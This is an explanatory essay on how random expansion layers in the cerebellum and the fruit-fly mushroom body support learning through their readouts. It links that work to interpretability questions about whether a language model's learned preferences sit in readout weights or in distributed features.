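# What random expansion coding in brains suggests about where learned values are stored

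## What does it mean to say where a learned value is stored?

Several brain circuits process their inputs with random expansion coding. A small number of input channels connect, through largely random wiring, to a much larger population of neurons, each of which fires only if its combined input passes a threshold. Another set of connections then converts this population's activity into a judgement or an action. In the mushroom body, the part of a fruit fly's brain that learns about smells, experience mainly changes these last connections. What the fly has learned to like or avoid therefore appears to be stored in those connections, while the larger population's response to the smell stays roughly the same.

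Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also acquire preferences in training. They take on some tasks and refuse others, and researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity, called a preference vector, that predicts how much the model favours a given task. People who want to check or change these preferences need to know where they are stored. If models are like the fly in this respect, the preferences are stored in the readout, the part that turns a representation into a choice. Alternatively, they may be stored in features that are spread through the network and used by many other computations. Deciding between these possibilities requires defining some terms, including "where", which researchers use in at least four ways.

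### Synapses, weights and activity

A neuron is a cell that signals to other neurons across small junctions called synapses. Some synapses pass signals on more strongly than others, and a synapse is plastic if its strength changes with learning. Artificial neural networks are loosely based on this arrangement. Their units hold numbers called activations, and each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay fixed while people use the network. The activations vary with the input. On the usual view, a lasting memory is stored in synapses or weights, but researchers mostly record activity. Much of the confusion about where learned values are stored comes from this mismatch.

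Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each one. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

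Here h₀ is the token's starting vector. Attn is the output of a layer's attention module, which moves information between tokens, and MLP is the output of its multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at one token. Because each layer adds its output to the vector, whatever an early layer writes remains available to later layers unless something cancels it. A last set of weights turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

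A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features in directions, which are fixed proportions of activity across many units. This works often enough to be useful, though Barez and colleagues list features that no single direction captures.

Researchers use directions for probing and steering. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activity, trained to predict something, such as whether a sentence is true. To steer a model, researchers add a vector v to its activity h with some strength α, giving h + αv, and observe what the model does. The vector can be the probe's weights or the difference between the average activity in two conditions.

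"Value" here means any learned quantity that makes a system favour one thing over another. The simplest case is valence, the positive or negative worth attached to a stimulus, which an animal shows by approaching or avoiding it. A preference is a value that shows in choices between options, including a language model's choices between tasks. None of these terms implies that the system feels anything.

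### One equation, two places to put a value

Suppose an animal or a network receives an input x, say a smell. Its representation φ(x) is a list of numbers, one per feature. The readout w is another list, with one weight per feature, and the judgement is the weighted sum

y = w · φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

Suppose a smell has two features, fruitiness and smokiness, and y is an animal's tendency to approach it. The animal likes fruit and dislikes smoke, so its readout weights are w = (1, −1). A smell with fruitiness 2 and smokiness 1 gives y = 2 − 1 = 1. Now the animal learns that fruit is better than it thought. Learning could double the readout weight on fruitiness, which gives y = 2×2 − 1 = 3. It could also double the feature itself, so that the same smell registers a fruitiness of 4, which gives y = 4 − 1 = 3. Both changes give the same y for every possible smell. More generally, replacing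 the features φ with Aφ and the weights w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw leaves y unchanged for any invertible matrix A, so someone who observes only y can't tell whether learning changed the weights or the features.

A second output breaks the tie. Suppose the animal also estimates how ripe the fruit is, and this estimate z depends only on fruitiness, so z = φ₁(x).

| | Fruitiness | Smokiness | Approach, y | Ripeness, z |
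|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Double the readout weight | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Double the feature | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

After the readout change, the animal wants the fruit more but judges its ripeness as before. After the feature change, it wants the fruit more and also overestimates its ripeness. The difference would be larger with a hundred outputs, because changing one readout weight alters one output, while changing the feature alters every output that uses it. Location therefore matters in practice to anyone editing a learned value. Changing a readout would be better for correcting one choice, while changing a shared feature would be better for shifting a whole family of choices together, although any other outputs that use the feature would change too.

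In a network with many layers, the division between φ and w is partly a matter of choice. The weights of layer 10 read out layer 9 and also produce the input to layer 11. It is useful to classify weights by how much later computation depends on their output. Weights act as a readout if they feed a single decision, and they create a distributed feature if they write a property into the residual stream, where dozens of later components use it.

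### Four senses of "stored in"

Saying that a value is stored in some part of a brain or a network may mean that learning changed the weights there, that an observer can decode the value there, that an intervention there changes choices, or that removing that part makes the value disappear. Each claim needs its own kind of experiment, and showing that one is true does not show that the others are.

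Neuroscientists face this problem when they search for the engram, the physical basis of a memory. The review *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* requires three kinds of evidence: correlation (the activity accompanies the memory), blockade (interrupting the activity disrupts the memory) and mimicry (artificially producing the activity produces the memory). Blockade is evidence that the activity is necessary for the memory, and mimicry is evidence that it is sufficient. Even all three together may not fully explain the memory. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) defends interventions on cells as a research strategy but argues that they cannot explain memory by themselves. It also argues that an engram may be a causal pattern that different physical structures can realise, rather than one stable object.

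One way to locate a learned value is to find which weights changed. In an artificial network, anyone with both versions can subtract the old weights from the new. In a brain this is much harder, and the answer may depend on when one looks. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that tunes movements, seems to learn quickly in its outer cortex and then pass the result on to the brainstem or to deeper nuclei. *Principles of operation of a cerebellar learning circuit* (2020) infers this from a circuit model and from eye-tracking movements whose learning generalised differently early and late in a block of 1,000 trials, but notes that direct physiological evidence was missing. *Interactions between circuit architecture and plasticity in a closed-loop cerebellar system* (2024) also infers plasticity in the brainstem, using animals with several days of practice, and expects plasticity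 to be divided differently between the sites at other stages of learning. If learning is passed on in this way, the memory ends up in different synapses from those that changed first.

Decoding is easier to do, but its results are also easier to over-interpret. A probe can succeed because it detects something correlated with the property of interest, or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any labels. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. But even when a probe does detect the property itself, that does not show that the network uses it.

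If y = w · φ(x), as in the equation above, a probe trained on φ(x) to predict y will recover w even when learning never changed φ. A researcher who knew in advance which smells the animal would come to like could have trained such a probe and "decoded" the liking from φ before the animal had learned anything.

Experiments have shown that a network can use activity from which a probe decodes a value poorly, and make little use of activity from which the probe decodes it well. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of an image, on a counting task. In the middle layers, the tokens that covered the objects influenced the model's answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from such tokens accurately, but swapping their activity had little effect on the answer.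 *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a similar gap between decodability and use in models of balanced brackets, which are simple enough that the true structure can always be computed.

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) offers a case closer to values. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper and less after a loss they have actually settled. Walsh and Barkett looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. From 756 matched pairs of prompts they built a direction at layer 18, which also separated the two conditions on new prompts. Then they steered the model both ways along that direction while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength they tried, and the average change was small and upward whichever way they steered.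 The direction therefore distinguished the two kinds of loss but did not control the bets. About a quarter of the 648 prompts were dropped from each comparison because they lacked a valid answer, and this is one direction in one small model, so some other representation of the distinction might well control the bets.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a strong reason to doubt that a value is stored wherever an intervention changes the choice. They tried to make the answers of Alpaca-7B more truthful. This model has 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units inside its attention modules. An earlier method had used probes to choose 16 heads and then steered those. With that method's rough steering vectors, the chosen heads did far better than random ones, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is stored there. Wang and Veitch then searched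 for the best possible edit at each location. With these edits, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen 16, and both came close to fine-tuning that could adjust every head. When they tried 24 single heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well on the probe.

A likely reason is that every head writes into the same residual stream, so that a well-aimed push from many places reaches the same machinery downstream. Their method also shows how close weight edits and steering are. Let o be the vector of head outputs and W the matrix that maps it into the residual stream. Adding the product of two vectors, b and aᵀ, to W gives

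(W + b aᵀ) o = W o + (a · o) b

This amounts to steering along b with a strength that depends on the input. The edit can change behaviour even at a place that had no special part in producing that behaviour before the edit.

Different interventions can also point to different places for a stored fact. Causal tracing disrupts a model's activity and then restores it piece by piece, to find which piece brings the right answer back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layers it identified poorly predicted where editing the weights would best change the fact. The relation seems to vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two measures in models that write by filling in blanks. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because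 edits to Dream kept working well beyond the layers that tracing had marked.

That leaves removal. Given a probe direction w, a researcher can delete it from the activity h:

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

If the model then loses the value, the information along w was contributing to it, provided the deletion did not also damage neighbouring features. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold a second copy or reach the same behaviour by another path. A value stored in three redundant copies would survive any test that removes only one of them.

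### What the two hypotheses predict

The readout hypothesis holds that learning stores the value in w and does not change φ. The distributed-feature hypothesis holds that learning builds the value into φ, where many later computations use it.

| Test | If the value sits in a readout | If the value is a distributed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Compare weights before and after learning | Changes lie in the connections that read the representation out | Changes lie in the connections that build the representation, probably across several layers |
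| Decode the value from φ(x) | A probe succeeds, and does about as well on φ(x) from before learning | A probe does better after learning, and one direction predicts many kinds of choice |
| Intervene | Changing one readout weight shifts one choice | Changing the feature shifts every choice that uses it |
| Remove | Cutting the readout abolishes the value and spares the ability to tell stimuli apart | Deleting the feature also harms other abilities, unless copies remain |

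A successful probe is consistent with both columns, and so is a steering vector that changes a single behaviour, because pushing φ along w raises y whether or not learning changed φ. The informative experiments compare the system before and after learning, or measure several outputs at once, as with the ripeness estimate in the example.

Mixtures are also possible, and we might expect them in language models. Pretraining might build a broad feature for what people approve of, and post-training might then mainly change how strongly the model's choices depend on it. Someone who compared the weights before and after post-training would find the learned value in the readout, while someone who steered the finished model would find it in a shared feature, and both would be right about what they measured.

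## How can a simple readout learn from a random expansion?

In the example of the animal that likes fruit, the readout had features that suited its task. The features of a random expansion aren't chosen for any task, so it isn't obvious that a weighted sum of them could learn anything useful. Two theories of the cerebellum, published within two years of each other, explain why it can.

### The cerebellum as a pattern separator

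Mossy fibres carry information about the body, the senses and planned movements into the cerebellar cortex. There they contact the granule cells, which form an expansion layer and are the most numerous type of cell in the brain. Each granule cell receives input from only about four mossy fibres. Granule cells connect to Purkinje cells, which provide the only output of this cortex. Each Purkinje cell receives input from about 200,000 granule cells and from one climbing fibre, which provides the teaching signal in both theories.

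Marr (1969), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, described the step from mossy fibres to granule cells as a pattern separator. Suppose a granule cell fires only when R particular mossy fibres are active together. Two inputs that share a fraction q of their active fibres share only about q^R of their groups of R fibres. With R = 4, inputs that overlap by 70% share about 24% of these groups, and inputs that overlap by 50% share about 6%. A Purkinje cell can therefore respond to one input and not the other, even when their mossy fibre patterns are similar.

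In Marr's theory, learning strengthens synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells, and no other synapse has to change. Marr argued that making the synapses onto granule cells adjustable would gain nothing, because too many Purkinje cells share each granule cell. Each granule cell contacts at least 300 Purkinje cells, and Marr estimated that each of those learns about 200 patterns, which makes some 60,000 associations. Almost any synapse onto a granule cell will be needed for at least one of them. The ripeness estimate in the fruit example illustrated the same difficulty on a small scale.

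Marr assumed that mossy fibres connect to granule cells at random, although he gave reasons to think they don't. For instance, the fibres tend to end in clumps, so neighbouring granule cells share more inputs than they would by chance. The assumption made the calculations possible, and Marr expected a real cerebellum to store at least as much as a randomly connected one.

Albus (1971) independently reached a similar theory in *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*. He started from the perceptron, an early artificial network in which fixed and sometimes random connections feed a layer of threshold units, and only the readout of that layer learns. Albus argued that learning must mostly weaken synapses to be stable, whereas in Marr's theory it strengthens them. But both theories put the learned quantity in the connections from granule cells to Purkinje cells.

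### A problem that no readout of the raw inputs can solve

Albus illustrated the benefit of expansion with the exclusive-or problem. The readout receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and should fire only when exactly one is on. Suppose it fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ. It must stay silent when both inputs are off, so θ can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so any weights that meet these conditions also make the readout fire when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

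Now put five expansion cells between the inputs and the readout. Albus supposed that they respond as follows.

| Inputs | Expansion cells | The readout should |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10000 | stay silent |
| 01 | 00100 | fire |
| 10 | 01001 | fire |
| 11 | 00010 | stay silent |

A readout with a weight of 1 on the second and third cells, 0 on the others and a threshold of one half gets all four cases right. Learning these weights takes at most one adjustment per pattern.

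The expansion cells need a threshold. A cell that only passed on x₁ + x₂ would add nothing, since the readout can already form that sum. A cell that fires only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5 detects when both inputs are on. The readout can then use that cell's output, φ, to compute x₁ + x₂ − 2φ, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows of the table. If a random expansion has enough cells with different inputs and thresholds, some will by chance respond to one combination of inputs and not to its neighbours.

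The most extreme expansion gives every possible input pattern its own cell, which Albus called a binary decoder. Its readout can learn any classification, but N fibres require 2^N cells, which is over a million for 20 fibres. It also cannot generalise, because two patterns that differ in a single fibre activate entirely different cells, so nothing learned about one carries over to the other. Albus proposed a middle course in which N fibres feed 100N cells and at most 1% of the cells are active at once. In a computer simulation with 20 mossy fibres and 2,000 granule cells, two very similar patterns produced responses that agreed in some cells and differed in others. The readout could therefore generalise from the cells that agreed and use the cells that differed to tell the patterns apart.

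The principle extends beyond exclusive-or. According to *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020), a linear readout can approximate any continuous function of the input if the random expansion is large enough and only its most active cells remain on. But the expansion might need far more cells than an animal has. Finding out what a layer of realistic size can support requires a measure of how much variety it adds.

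### Measuring the variety with dimension

Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, supplied such a measure and worked out how it depends on the wiring. Their model has N input channels with activity s and M expansion cells with activity

m = Θ(Js − θ)

J is an M × N matrix of connection strengths. Each cell receives K inputs, so each row of J has K nonzero entries, placed at random. θ holds the thresholds. The step function Θ gives 1 where its argument is positive and 0 elsewhere, so each cell is either on or off. The coding level, f, is the fraction of cells that are on for a typical input. Raising the thresholds lowers f.

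Present many stimuli, record m for each, and compute the covariance matrix C, which holds the variance of every cell and the covariance of every pair. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of C measure how much the population's activity varies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The dimension is

dim(m) = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If activity varies equally in three directions and not at all in any other, the dimension is 3²/3 = 3. If the variance is 3 in one direction and 1 in another, the dimension is 4²/10 = 1.6, because the weaker direction counts as less than a full dimension.

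This definition shows why the threshold matters. Without a threshold, the expansion cells would compute Js, and their activity could vary in at most N directions because all of it derives from N numbers. At most N eigenvalues would then be nonzero, and for N eigenvalues (Σλ)² never exceeds NΣλ². The dimension of a purely linear expansion therefore can't exceed N, however many cells it has.

Sompolinsky's lecture in *Sensory Representations in Deep Networks* gives an example with 100 inputs and 1,000 expansion cells. Without a threshold, the cloud of responses is rotated in the larger space but stays 100-dimensional. With a threshold, it spreads into all 1,000 directions, though unevenly. The largest 100 eigenvalues still hold more of the variance than they would if the responses were truly random, so the measure above gives a dimension below 1,000.

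It helps to rewrite the dimension in terms of correlations. If all M cells have the same variance, and ρ² is the average squared correlation between two different cells, then

dim(m) = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ²)

With 2,000 cells and ρ² = 0.002, which corresponds to typical correlations of about 0.045, the dimension is 400. Even these weak correlations reduce the dimension to a fifth of its maximum. As the number of cells, M, grows, the dimension approaches 1/ρ², here 500, so adding cells of the same kind soon stops helping.

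### Why a few inputs per cell are enough

In the model, sampling more inputs per cell adds variety only up to a point. With K = 1, each cell copies a single channel, so 2,000 cells amount to 40 copies each of 50 channels, with a dimension of at most 50. Mixing helps because the number of possible combinations rises very fast. Fifty channels can form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and about 100 million groups of seven. If 2,000 cells each sample seven channels at random, two cells will almost never sample the same seven.

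Increasing the number of inputs per cell much further adds little variety and makes the cells more alike. Two cells that each sample 7 of 50 channels share about one input on average. If each sampled 25, they would share about half of their inputs, and their activity would tend to rise and fall together. Connections also take up space and use energy. If a circuit can support only a certain number of them, giving each cell more inputs means having fewer cells.

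Litwin-Kumar and colleagues calculated which K, the number of inputs per expansion cell, gives the highest dimension in two real circuits. With 50 channels and 2,000 expansion cells, roughly the numbers in the fly's mushroom body, the dimension peaks at K = 7. With 7,000 mossy fibres and 209,000 granule cells, roughly the inputs that can reach one Purkinje cell, it peaks at K = 4. Kenyon cells actually receive about 7 inputs, and granule cells about 4.

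The agreement is impressive, but anatomists had counted these inputs before anyone built the model, and other theories also predict small numbers. Billings, Piasini and colleagues (2014), in *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, arrived at few connections per cell by asking how a sparse code can avoid losing information, without considering learning. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* reaches the same conclusion by studying how networks make overlapping patterns less correlated. So the match supports the general idea of a sparsely wired expansion more strongly than it supports the claim that evolution favoured maximum dimension.

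Comparing the complete wiring diagrams of two flies provided a more demanding test. One fly had unusually many Kenyon cells of one type, and each of these cells sampled fewer odour channels than usual. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* applied the dimension model to both brains and found that the best number of inputs was also lower for the fly with more of these cells. A second type of Kenyon cell fitted less well, since its surplus cells had both fewer and weaker inputs. In earlier experiments, when researchers genetically increased the number of Kenyon cells, the incoming fibres instead grew more contact sites.

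The discussion so far concerns random categories, in which similar inputs may need different outputs. In *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023) found that a few inputs per expansion cell can also suffice when the readout has to learn a smooth function, as in controlling a limb. A network with four inputs per cell performed about as well as one with every possible connection, provided that each input channel already carried a mixture of the relevant variables. When separate groups of channels each carried a single variable, sparse wiring did much worse because many expansion cells received nearly the same information.

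### What the readout learns, and how often it is wrong

Suppose an animal meets P smells, and each turns out to be good (v = +1) or bad (v = −1). Smell number μ produces the expansion-layer activity m^μ. A very simple learning rule changes each readout weight according to whether its cell was active and what the outcome was:

w = Σ_μ (m^μ − f) v^μ

A rule like this, in which the change at a synapse depends only on what happens on its two sides, is called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. During a good smell, the synapses of cells that are on gain weight, and those of cells that are off lose a little. Subtracting f, the average activity, keeps the weights from drifting in one direction just because some cells are always on.

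When a new smell produces activity m, the readout computes

y = w · (m − f) = Σ_μ v^μ (m^μ − f) · (m − f)

and approaches if y is positive. The right-hand side shows what the readout is doing. It adds up the valences of all the past smells, weighting each one by how much its pattern overlaps with the present one. The weights hold the valences, and the expansion determines which smells count as similar.

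Errors arise because the overlaps with unrelated smells aren't exactly zero. Suppose the new smell is a noisy repeat of smell ν. The term for ν in the sum is the signal, and the other P − 1 terms are interference. Let Δ be the noise in the expansion layer, where 0 means the pattern comes back identical and 1 means it is no closer to the original than a random smell's pattern.

The signal is the overlap between the new pattern and the stored one, with the sign of the correct valence. For a perfect repeat, its magnitude would average Σλ, the total variance of the layer. Noise reduces this to (1 − Δ)Σλ.

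The interference averages zero, since the other smells are equally likely to be good or bad. Its spread is what matters. For two independent patterns drawn from a population with covariance C, the average squared overlap is Σλ². With P smells in memory, the variance of the interference is therefore about PΣλ². Dividing the squared signal by this variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (1 − Δ)² (Σλ)² / (P Σλ²) = dim(m) (1 − Δ)² / P

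This is the reason for defining dimension in that particular way. The quantity that measures how evenly activity spreads also determines how many associations a Hebbian readout can hold. If the interference follows a bell curve, the readout is wrong whenever the interference outweighs the signal in the opposite direction, and the chance of that is

error = ½ erfc(√(SNR/2))

where erfc, the complementary error function, is a standard way to write the tail of a bell curve.

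Some made-up but plausible numbers show how this plays out.

| Dimension | Noise, Δ | Smells learned, P | SNR | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.2 | 100 | 2.56 | 5.5% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 400 | 0.64 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.32 | 29% |
| 400 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.64 | 21% |

Quadrupling the number of smells raises the error from 5.5% to 21%, because every association uses the same weights and interferes with all the others. The third row describes a readout attached directly to 50 independent channels, with no expansion. It gets nearly three in ten valences wrong, which is only modestly better than guessing.

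Other learning rules can do better than the Hebbian one, for example by changing the weights only after mistakes. The formula also assumes that a smell's valence is unrelated to the smell itself. If all fruity smells were good, a new fruity smell would overlap mostly with good ones, and those overlaps would help the readout predict its valence.

### Telling inputs apart without treating every repeat as new

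The last row of the table shows a problem that the early theories did not address. The expansion separates different smells, but because it applies the same operation to every input, it also separates two sniffs of the same smell, which differ slightly. Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, showed that random expansion amplifies the variability of its inputs, and more so when the code is sparser. In an example from Sompolinsky's lecture, noise of 0.2 at the input becomes 0.6 after one expansion.

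Expansion can lose much of its benefit if it also increases noise. In the table, raising the dimension from 50 to 400 would by itself cut the error from 29% to 5.5%. If the noise also rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the error falls only to 21%. With noise above about 0.72, this readout would do better on the raw inputs.

Adding cells keeps reducing the error when the inputs are free of noise, but with noisy inputs the error levels off. Sompolinsky reports that this happened with several ways of training the readout. One reason, which follows from the correlation formula, is that the dimension also levels off. The other is that more cells give a more precise copy of the same amplified noise.

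The best coding level is therefore a compromise. When fewer cells respond to each smell, different smells share fewer active cells, which raises the dimension, but repeats of the same smell also share fewer. Babadi and Sompolinsky found that with random weights the error is lowest at an intermediate sparseness. Kenyon cells are consistent with this, as only 5–10% respond to a typical smell.

A code with one Kenyon cell per odour would be the fly's version of the binary decoder. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* explains that such a code could represent only about 2,000 odours, that the fly would miss an odour whenever its one cell failed to respond, and that the code would prevent useful generalisation. Most natural odours are mixtures that vary from one source to the next, and an animal that has learned about one ripe banana should know something about other bananas.

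How much generalisation is useful depends on the task. Xie and colleagues trained readouts on two families of problems. In the first, the network assigned random input patterns to random categories, much like learning arbitrary valences for smells. The best coding level stayed below 0.1 whatever the number of associations, the noise or the dimension of the input. In the second, the readout produced a continuous output that changed gradually with the input, as when predicting the position of an arm. Denser codes did better on these problems, and the best code was denser when the output varied more slowly. This effect was strongest when there were few training examples.

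Their explanation starts from the overlap of two patterns, K(x, x′) = h(x) · h(x′)/M, where h(x) is the expansion-layer activity for input x. This K is a function, called the kernel, and has nothing to do with the number of inputs per cell. One can break any target function into components, from broad trends to fine detail, much as one breaks a sound into low and high frequencies. If the target contains an amount c_α of component α, and the kernel gives that component a strength λ_α, then

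error = C₁ Σ_α (c_α / (C₂ + λ_α))²

where C₁ and C₂ are the same for all components. A component with a large λ_α adds little to the error, so the readout learns it easily. Dense codes put more of their strength into broad trends, while sparse codes put relatively more into fine detail. Arbitrary categories consist largely of fine detail, because neighbouring inputs can have opposite labels. The path of an arm consists mostly of broad trends.

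Dimension is the right quantity for arbitrary likes and dislikes, but it is a poor guide to smooth problems, where a layer of lower dimension may learn faster from the same examples. This difference may also explain why several groups found granule cells densely active during movement, when Marr and Albus had predicted sparse activity. Xie and colleagues argue that motor tasks call for dense activity. Granule cells are difficult to record from because they are tiny and tightly packed, and the results have not all agreed. The review *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* describes an early test with negative findings, then newer evidence that granule cell activity is high-dimensional and sparse and combines several senses nonlinearly.

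### When it pays to train the expansion

So far the connections into the expansion layer have been random and fixed, but the compromise is less severe if they can adapt. Babadi and Sompolinsky found that matching these synapses to the clusters in the input, so that all versions of one smell activate much the same cells, reduces both the noise and the excess overlap between different smells. This learning needs only experience of which smells occur. It doesn't involve valence, so it would improve the features without storing likes or dislikes in them.

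Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also considered the stronger case, in which a teaching signal about valence changes the inputs to the expansion cells. This learning helped little when each cell had only a few inputs, but became useful above about 10. Dense wiring then worked better than sparse wiring, the reverse of what they had found for random connections.

A rough calculation with the error formula suggests why. It treats a single expansion cell as a Hebbian readout of its own K inputs and assumes those inputs are independent, so their dimension is K. With 100 smells and noise of 0.2, a cell with 4 inputs has an SNR of about 0.026 and would misjudge valence 44% of the time, which is close to chance. A cell with 1,000 inputs has an SNR of 6.4 and would be wrong about 0.6% of the time. A cell with four inputs has too few weights to store the valences of a hundred smells, but the readout has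 enough because it pools thousands of these cells.

Training also changes what the layer represents. In the best trained layer that Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found, a cell's activity depended on both the identity of the input and its valence, and the dimension was lower. The correlation formula explains the drop. For example, the layer of 2,000 cells had a dimension of 400 before training. If training gives each cell's activity a correlation of 0.3 with valence, positive for half of the cells and negative for the rest, then valence adds a correlation between every pair of cells, and the dimension drops to a little under 100.

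Such a drop would cause more errors in a random layer, but here the readout improves because much of the remaining variation lies along the direction that separates the valences. The formula SNR = dim(m)(1 − Δ)²/P no longer applies, since it was derived for expansion patterns that carry no information about valence.

If every cell followed valence alone, the layer would have a dimension of 1, and the animal could no longer tell two good smells apart or learn later that one of them had turned bad. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, a study of monkeys, starts from a similar trade-off. Random mixing gives a high-dimensional code that discriminates well but generalises poorly, while a low-dimensional code built around the task's requirements generalises well but discriminates poorly.

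A layer trained this way is a small version of the distributed-feature hypothesis. Part of the value is now stored in φ instead of w, so a new readout attached to the same layer could use that part without relearning it. On this theory, whether that happens depends a good deal on how many inputs each cell has. Training the features does little for granule cells and Kenyon cells, which have only a handful of inputs each. Neurons in the cerebral cortex typically receive thousands of inputs, and for them the benefit of training the features can outweigh the loss of variety.

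## Where does a fruit fly store a learned like or dislike?

If this theory is right, a fly should store its likes and dislikes in the connections that read out its Kenyon cells, which form the expansion layer of the mushroom body. Biologists can test this in unusual detail, because the circuit has few parts and genetic tools let them switch chosen neurons on or off in a living fly. Most of their results support the prediction, but the fly has many readouts that influence each other, so a single lesson can leave traces in several places.

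### The path of one smell

A smell activates receptor neurons on the fly's antennae. Neurons with the same kind of receptor send signals to the same relay station. The fly has about 50 of these stations, which are the input channels of the random expansion. Roughly 150 projection neurons then carry the signals to the mushroom body on each side of the brain, and many of them also branch to a second region, the lateral horn.

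Each mushroom body has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, and a typical smell activates between 100 and 200 of them. The channels that feed a given Kenyon cell differ from fly to fly, so no single set of these cells represents vinegar in all flies.

The output fibres of the Kenyon cells run side by side in bundles called lobes. Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues divide the lobes into 15 compartments in *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* (2014). Each compartment contains the receiving branches of particular output neurons and the endings of particular dopamine neurons, which deliver teaching signals. A Kenyon cell's fibre passes through several compartments, so one smell reaches many output neurons. Only 34 output neurons on each side of the brain, of 21 types, carry signals from the lobes to the rest of the brain.

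Kenyon cells are selective, but most output neurons respond to almost any smell. The strength of their responses to a given smell varies between flies, which Aso and colleagues take as a sign that experience has adjusted the responses.

Each output neuron is a readout in the sense of the earlier equation, with its own weights on the Kenyon cells. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, add one more step and treat valence as a weighted sum over the output neurons. Without the connections among those neurons, this amounts to

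valence = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + …, with yᵢ = wᵢ · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the Kenyon cells' activity and yᵢ is the activity of output neuron i. The coefficient aᵢ is positive if that neuron promotes approach and negative if it promotes avoidance. In the model, a fly learns about a smell by changing only the weights wᵢ.

### How one shock tips the balance

Suppose a fly meets a new smell and receives an electric shock. The smell activates a particular set of Kenyon cells, whose fibres carry the signal into every compartment they cross. The shock activates dopamine neurons that end in only some of the compartments, including ones whose output neurons promote approach. Where the two signals coincide, the connections from the active Kenyon cells to the output neuron weaken. The next time the fly meets the smell, its approach neurons respond less than before, but its avoidance neurons respond as much as they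 did, so it moves away. Sugar instead triggers dopamine in other compartments, which weakens the connections to neurons that promote avoidance.

Jiang and Litwin-Kumar describe the change in a single weight with the rule

dw/dt = d̄k − k̄d

where k is the firing rate of the Kenyon cell, d is the firing rate of the dopamine neuron, and a bar marks an average over the recent past. If the smell comes first, k̄ is already high when the dopamine neuron fires, so the second term dominates and w falls. If the dopamine comes first, the first term dominates and w rises. A smell that predicts a shock therefore has the opposite effect from one that follows it. The output neuron's own activity does not appear in the rule. This differs from strictly Hebbian learning, because a third neuron controls whether the synapse between the other two changes.

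In this example with invented numbers, a smell activates 100 Kenyon cells, each of which contributes 0.1 to the activity of one approach neuron and 0.1 to that of one avoidance neuron. Both neurons have an activity of 10, so the difference between them is 0 and the fly has no preference. A shock then weakens each of the 100 active connections to the approach neuron by 80%, from 0.1 to 0.02. The table gives the responses to the trained smell and to two others, which also activate 100 Kenyon cells each.

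| Smell | Cells shared with the trained smell | Approach neuron | Avoidance neuron | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 100 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| Similar | 50 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Unrelated | 5 | 9.6 | 10 | −0.4 |

The fly now avoids the trained smell and is wary of the similar one, although it has never smelled the two together. It treats the unrelated smell almost as before, because two random sets of 100 cells drawn from the same 2,000 share only about five.

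### Recording the change at the synapse

Researchers had long seen that activity in the mushroom body changed with learning, but they could not tell whether the synapses themselves had changed. Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015) settled this in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila* by making electrical recordings from output neurons. They presented a smell, then used light to activate specific dopamine neurons in place of a real punishment. The flies learned to avoid the smell, and the input it produced in the output neuron shrank. The average drop was about 80%, according to Neuroscience News' *Observing Synaptic Plasticity While Flies Learn*, while the input from control smells showed no such reduction.

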